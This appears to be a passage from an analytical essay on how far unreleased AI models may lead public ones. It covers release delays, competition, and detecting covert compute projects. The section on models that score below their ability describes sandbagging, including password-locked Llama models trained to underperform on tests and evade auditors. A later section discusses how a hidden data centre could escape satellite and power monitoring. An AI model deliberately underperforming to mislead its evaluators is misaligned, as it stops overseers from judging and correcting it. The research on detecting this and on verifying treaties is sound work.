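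Extra chips alone would help a giant secret programme less than one might expect. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, a US national project that put computing resources under one organisation would probably bring scaling forward by about a year. Under the table's assumptions, a year's growth in compute adds 4 to 8 points if methods stay the same.

A company's silence is weak evidence that it has nothing to show. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a large lead, and a 20% chance that a company with such a lead would reveal it in any given quarter. After one silent quarter, the observer's estimate should fall only to 44%. If the company were 90% likely to reveal the lead, the estimate should fall to 9%. Anthropic's silence about Model 2 in August 2026, for example, meant very little. A company may also not know what its model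 can do until someone tries the right problem.

### Pace multiplied by delay

When progress is steady, outsiders can apply the earlier conversion from months to points to a release delay:

gap = pace of progress × delay before release

If capability improves by 15 index points a year, a three-month delay between training and release creates a gap of 3.75 points. At twice that pace, the same delay creates a gap of 7.5 points. A company could therefore truthfully say every year that it releases its models three months after training them, even as its private lead doubled. To hold the gap at 3.75 points, it would have to cut the delay to about six and a half weeks.

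Outsiders would also notice the change late. Public scores trail private scores by three months, so the public pace stays at 15 points a year for three months after the private pace doubles. The gap grows to 7.5 points in that time, but anyone who estimates it by multiplying the public pace by the delay still gets 3.75. Once the public pace rises, researchers need several more releases to distinguish the change from ordinary variation.

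Multiplying the delay by the average rate of progress can give the wrong gap when capabilities jump suddenly. If a company finished a model last week that is 6 points better than its public predecessor, the actual gap is 6 points, but one week at 15 points a year gives only 0.3. Such jumps also help explain why Epoch AI measured a larger gap for open-weight models than their lag would suggest.

The formula also lacks a delay to measure when a company never releases a model. The relevant time then runs until any public model reaches the same level. OpenAI never sold GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, but any gap it opened would have closed once GPT-6.2 Astra or a rival's model matched it. Specialised models need a separate calculation for each skill, since a model built for mathematics could be a year ahead in that subject and behind in everything else.

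A company can create a gap even without a release delay, by selling a weaker version of a model on the day it finishes the strong one. A researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to keep their base models to themselves and distil them into cheaper ones for customers. The gap would then be the ability lost in distillation.

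### Will the gap widen?

Competition gives companies a strong reason to release their models. A company that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a rival with a similar one, and it needs revenue to persuade investors to pay for the next training run. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies have to raise another $20 billion every year.

The pressure on a company to release a model depends on how close its nearest rival is. Stanford HAI found that the gap between the top models was shrinking in 2025. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. An American company with only Chinese rivals could therefore keep a model private for months before anyone sold an equal one, but not if another American company were a few weeks behind.

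The opposing argument is that a company may gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. AI Frontiers asks why a company would give competitors the tools that speed up its own research, and cites a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and that only its engineers can use. Chips that serve customers also can't be used for research. One researcher in the interviews suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, selling that computing would have to bring in ten times its cost to be as attractive.

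Safety work and fear of copying can lengthen the delay too. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Rivals can't distil a model whose outputs they never see, so a company that worries about copying has a reason to delay releasing a model until it has a better one.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments. The table shows the number of interviews in which each reason came up.

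| Reason to keep models internal | Interviews | Reason to release them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and fear of copying | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Customers' expertise in other fields | 4 |
| | | Secrets will spread anyway | 3 |

These counts show which arguments researchers find natural, but not whether those arguments are right. Field and colleagues invited a non-random group of 182 people and used Claude to categorize the answers. Their summary also gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected companies to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

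The following year's events did not fit either camp's view well. Field and colleagues defined a research-capable model broadly, as one that can meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier models. Several Claude models on sale in late 2026 almost certainly met that definition, so companies did not keep all such models to themselves. But they released some late and others not at all. Anthropic's staff were using Model 4 before the public knew it existed, and OpenAI was still withholding its mathematics model in November.

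The two arguments are also about different parts of the formula. Competition can limit the delay but not the pace, and a company whose internal models speed up its research will increase its lead even if its release schedule never changes. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so competition would have had to cut the company's delay by about half to keep the gap in points the same.

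A joint slowdown would weaken the pressure to release, since companies that wait together don't lose customers to each other. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, The Indian Express reported. As with OpenAI's pause in September, the effect on the gap would depend on whether they slowed training or only releases. If capabilities improved half as fast and the delay before release doubled, the gap would stay the same.

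### Models that score below their ability

Even an observer who can test a model may misjudge it. The usual cause is weak elicitation, where testers choose a poor prompt or harness and record a score below what the model can do. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to deal with. A model might learn during training to do worse when it detects a test, or a developer hoping to avoid regulation might train it to do so. The private lead looks smaller than it is if the unreleased model underperforms, and larger if the released one does.

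Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest to see whether testers could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five versions of an open-weight Llama model and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were not trained to underperform, but the team could give them odd behaviors, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers.

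The testers spent 160 hours reading answers, trying different prompts and examining activity inside the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three honest models as underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

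Training was much better at restoring a model's full performance than at revealing whether the model had been hiding ability. After training on a single correct answer from the test, every underperforming model returned to full performance. The same training raised some honest models' scores, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The honest models' gains did suggest that ordinary testing had missed part of what they could do.

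Someone could measure the gap without knowing which model was underperforming, by training the released and unreleased models in the same way and comparing their scores afterward. But outsiders need the developer's permission to train a closed or unreleased model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms for its own reasons. They used one base model and one team of testers, so their results don't give a general detection rate.

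Small amounts of underperformance matter. Taylor and colleagues required each underperforming model to lose at least 10 percentage points on some test. On the logistic scale behind the ECI, a fall from 60% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 3 equals about three months of frontier progress, which is longer than the best estimate of Model 4's lead.

### Could a whole project stay secret?

The unreleased models described so far belong to known companies. A government, or a company nobody is watching, might also build a model well ahead of theirs. Building it would require chips, electricity, staff and money, and researchers who study how to enforce AI treaties have examined the traces each would leave.

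Chips are the best starting point because so few factories make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. That million is a rough and loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips as fast as H100s would be more than four-fifths of the capacity Anthropic was using in December 2025.

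Governments could do better than outsiders who have only public data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips if they worked together and used manufacturers' customer records, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That would leave about 300,000 of 20.2 million chips unaccounted for. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group acknowledges substantial uncertainty about its modelling of covert projects.

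Investigators can also look for the buildings that house the chips. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of four sizes with the compute each could supply in 90 days if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

| H100 equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | 90-day training run (FLOP) | Compared with known models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.5% of GPT-4 |
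| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | A seventh of GPT-4 |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times GPT-4 |
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | The same signs on a much larger scale | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Two-thirds of Grok-3 |

Satellite images work well for finding large data centres if nobody is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Electricity records are harder to interpret, since a constant load of 10 megawatts could equally come from a cryptocurrency mine or a chemical plant. Local permits can also mislead. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how SpaceXAI powered Colossus 2, in Memphis, with gas turbines across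 the state line in Mississippi. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are unreliable on their own.

A determined builder could remove many of these signs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a cluster of 100,000 H100s could work under water, but that training runs need too much hands-on maintenance to make this attractive. Disguising the site as an ordinary industrial building would be easier. The site could also use a private power source. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some naval reactors produce more than the 130 megawatts required. It also estimates that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so the same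 computation would need 51 megawatts two years later. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

A secret project at such a site would still struggle to get ahead of the known companies. Matching the informal figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest model of 2026 would take 100,000 H100s more than a year. To match that model in 90 days, the project would need methods 4.2 times as efficient as the known companies'. That efficiency advantage amounts to a head start of 4 months if efficiency improves 60-fold a year, or 16 months if it improves threefold. Getting well ahead of the frontier would require an even larger advantage.

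The project might find some of those methods without leaving any physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed fewer than eight H100 equivalents for about half of those innovations. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so to be sure of its methods, the project would eventually have to test them on a larger, more visible cluster.

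People are probably harder to hide than small experiments. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, so colleagues might notice if dozens stopped publishing and changed jobs. A large site also needs technicians and suppliers, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a compartmentalised state project would give many people the chance to disclose it. If each of 1,000 staff had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing the project in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%, compared with 10% for 100 staff. Secrecy would therefore be easier if AI systems did more of the research and fewer staff were needed.

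Financial records can reveal chip rentals and hiring. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, renting 100,000 H100s for 90 days would cost between $324 million and $648 million. A start-up could hardly raise that much without investors talking, but a large state could place it in a classified budget. A secret state project is therefore more plausible than a secret start-up, especially if the state has its own chips and power.

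A known company would find it much easier to hide a project, because its chips and buildings are already visible and only their use is secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and other proposals describe ways to monitor declared sites, including tamper-evident cameras and checks that a building matches its plans. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of inspectors, power measurements and repeat runs of declared training jobs to work at such sites, provided governments grant the access, which outsiders don't have today.
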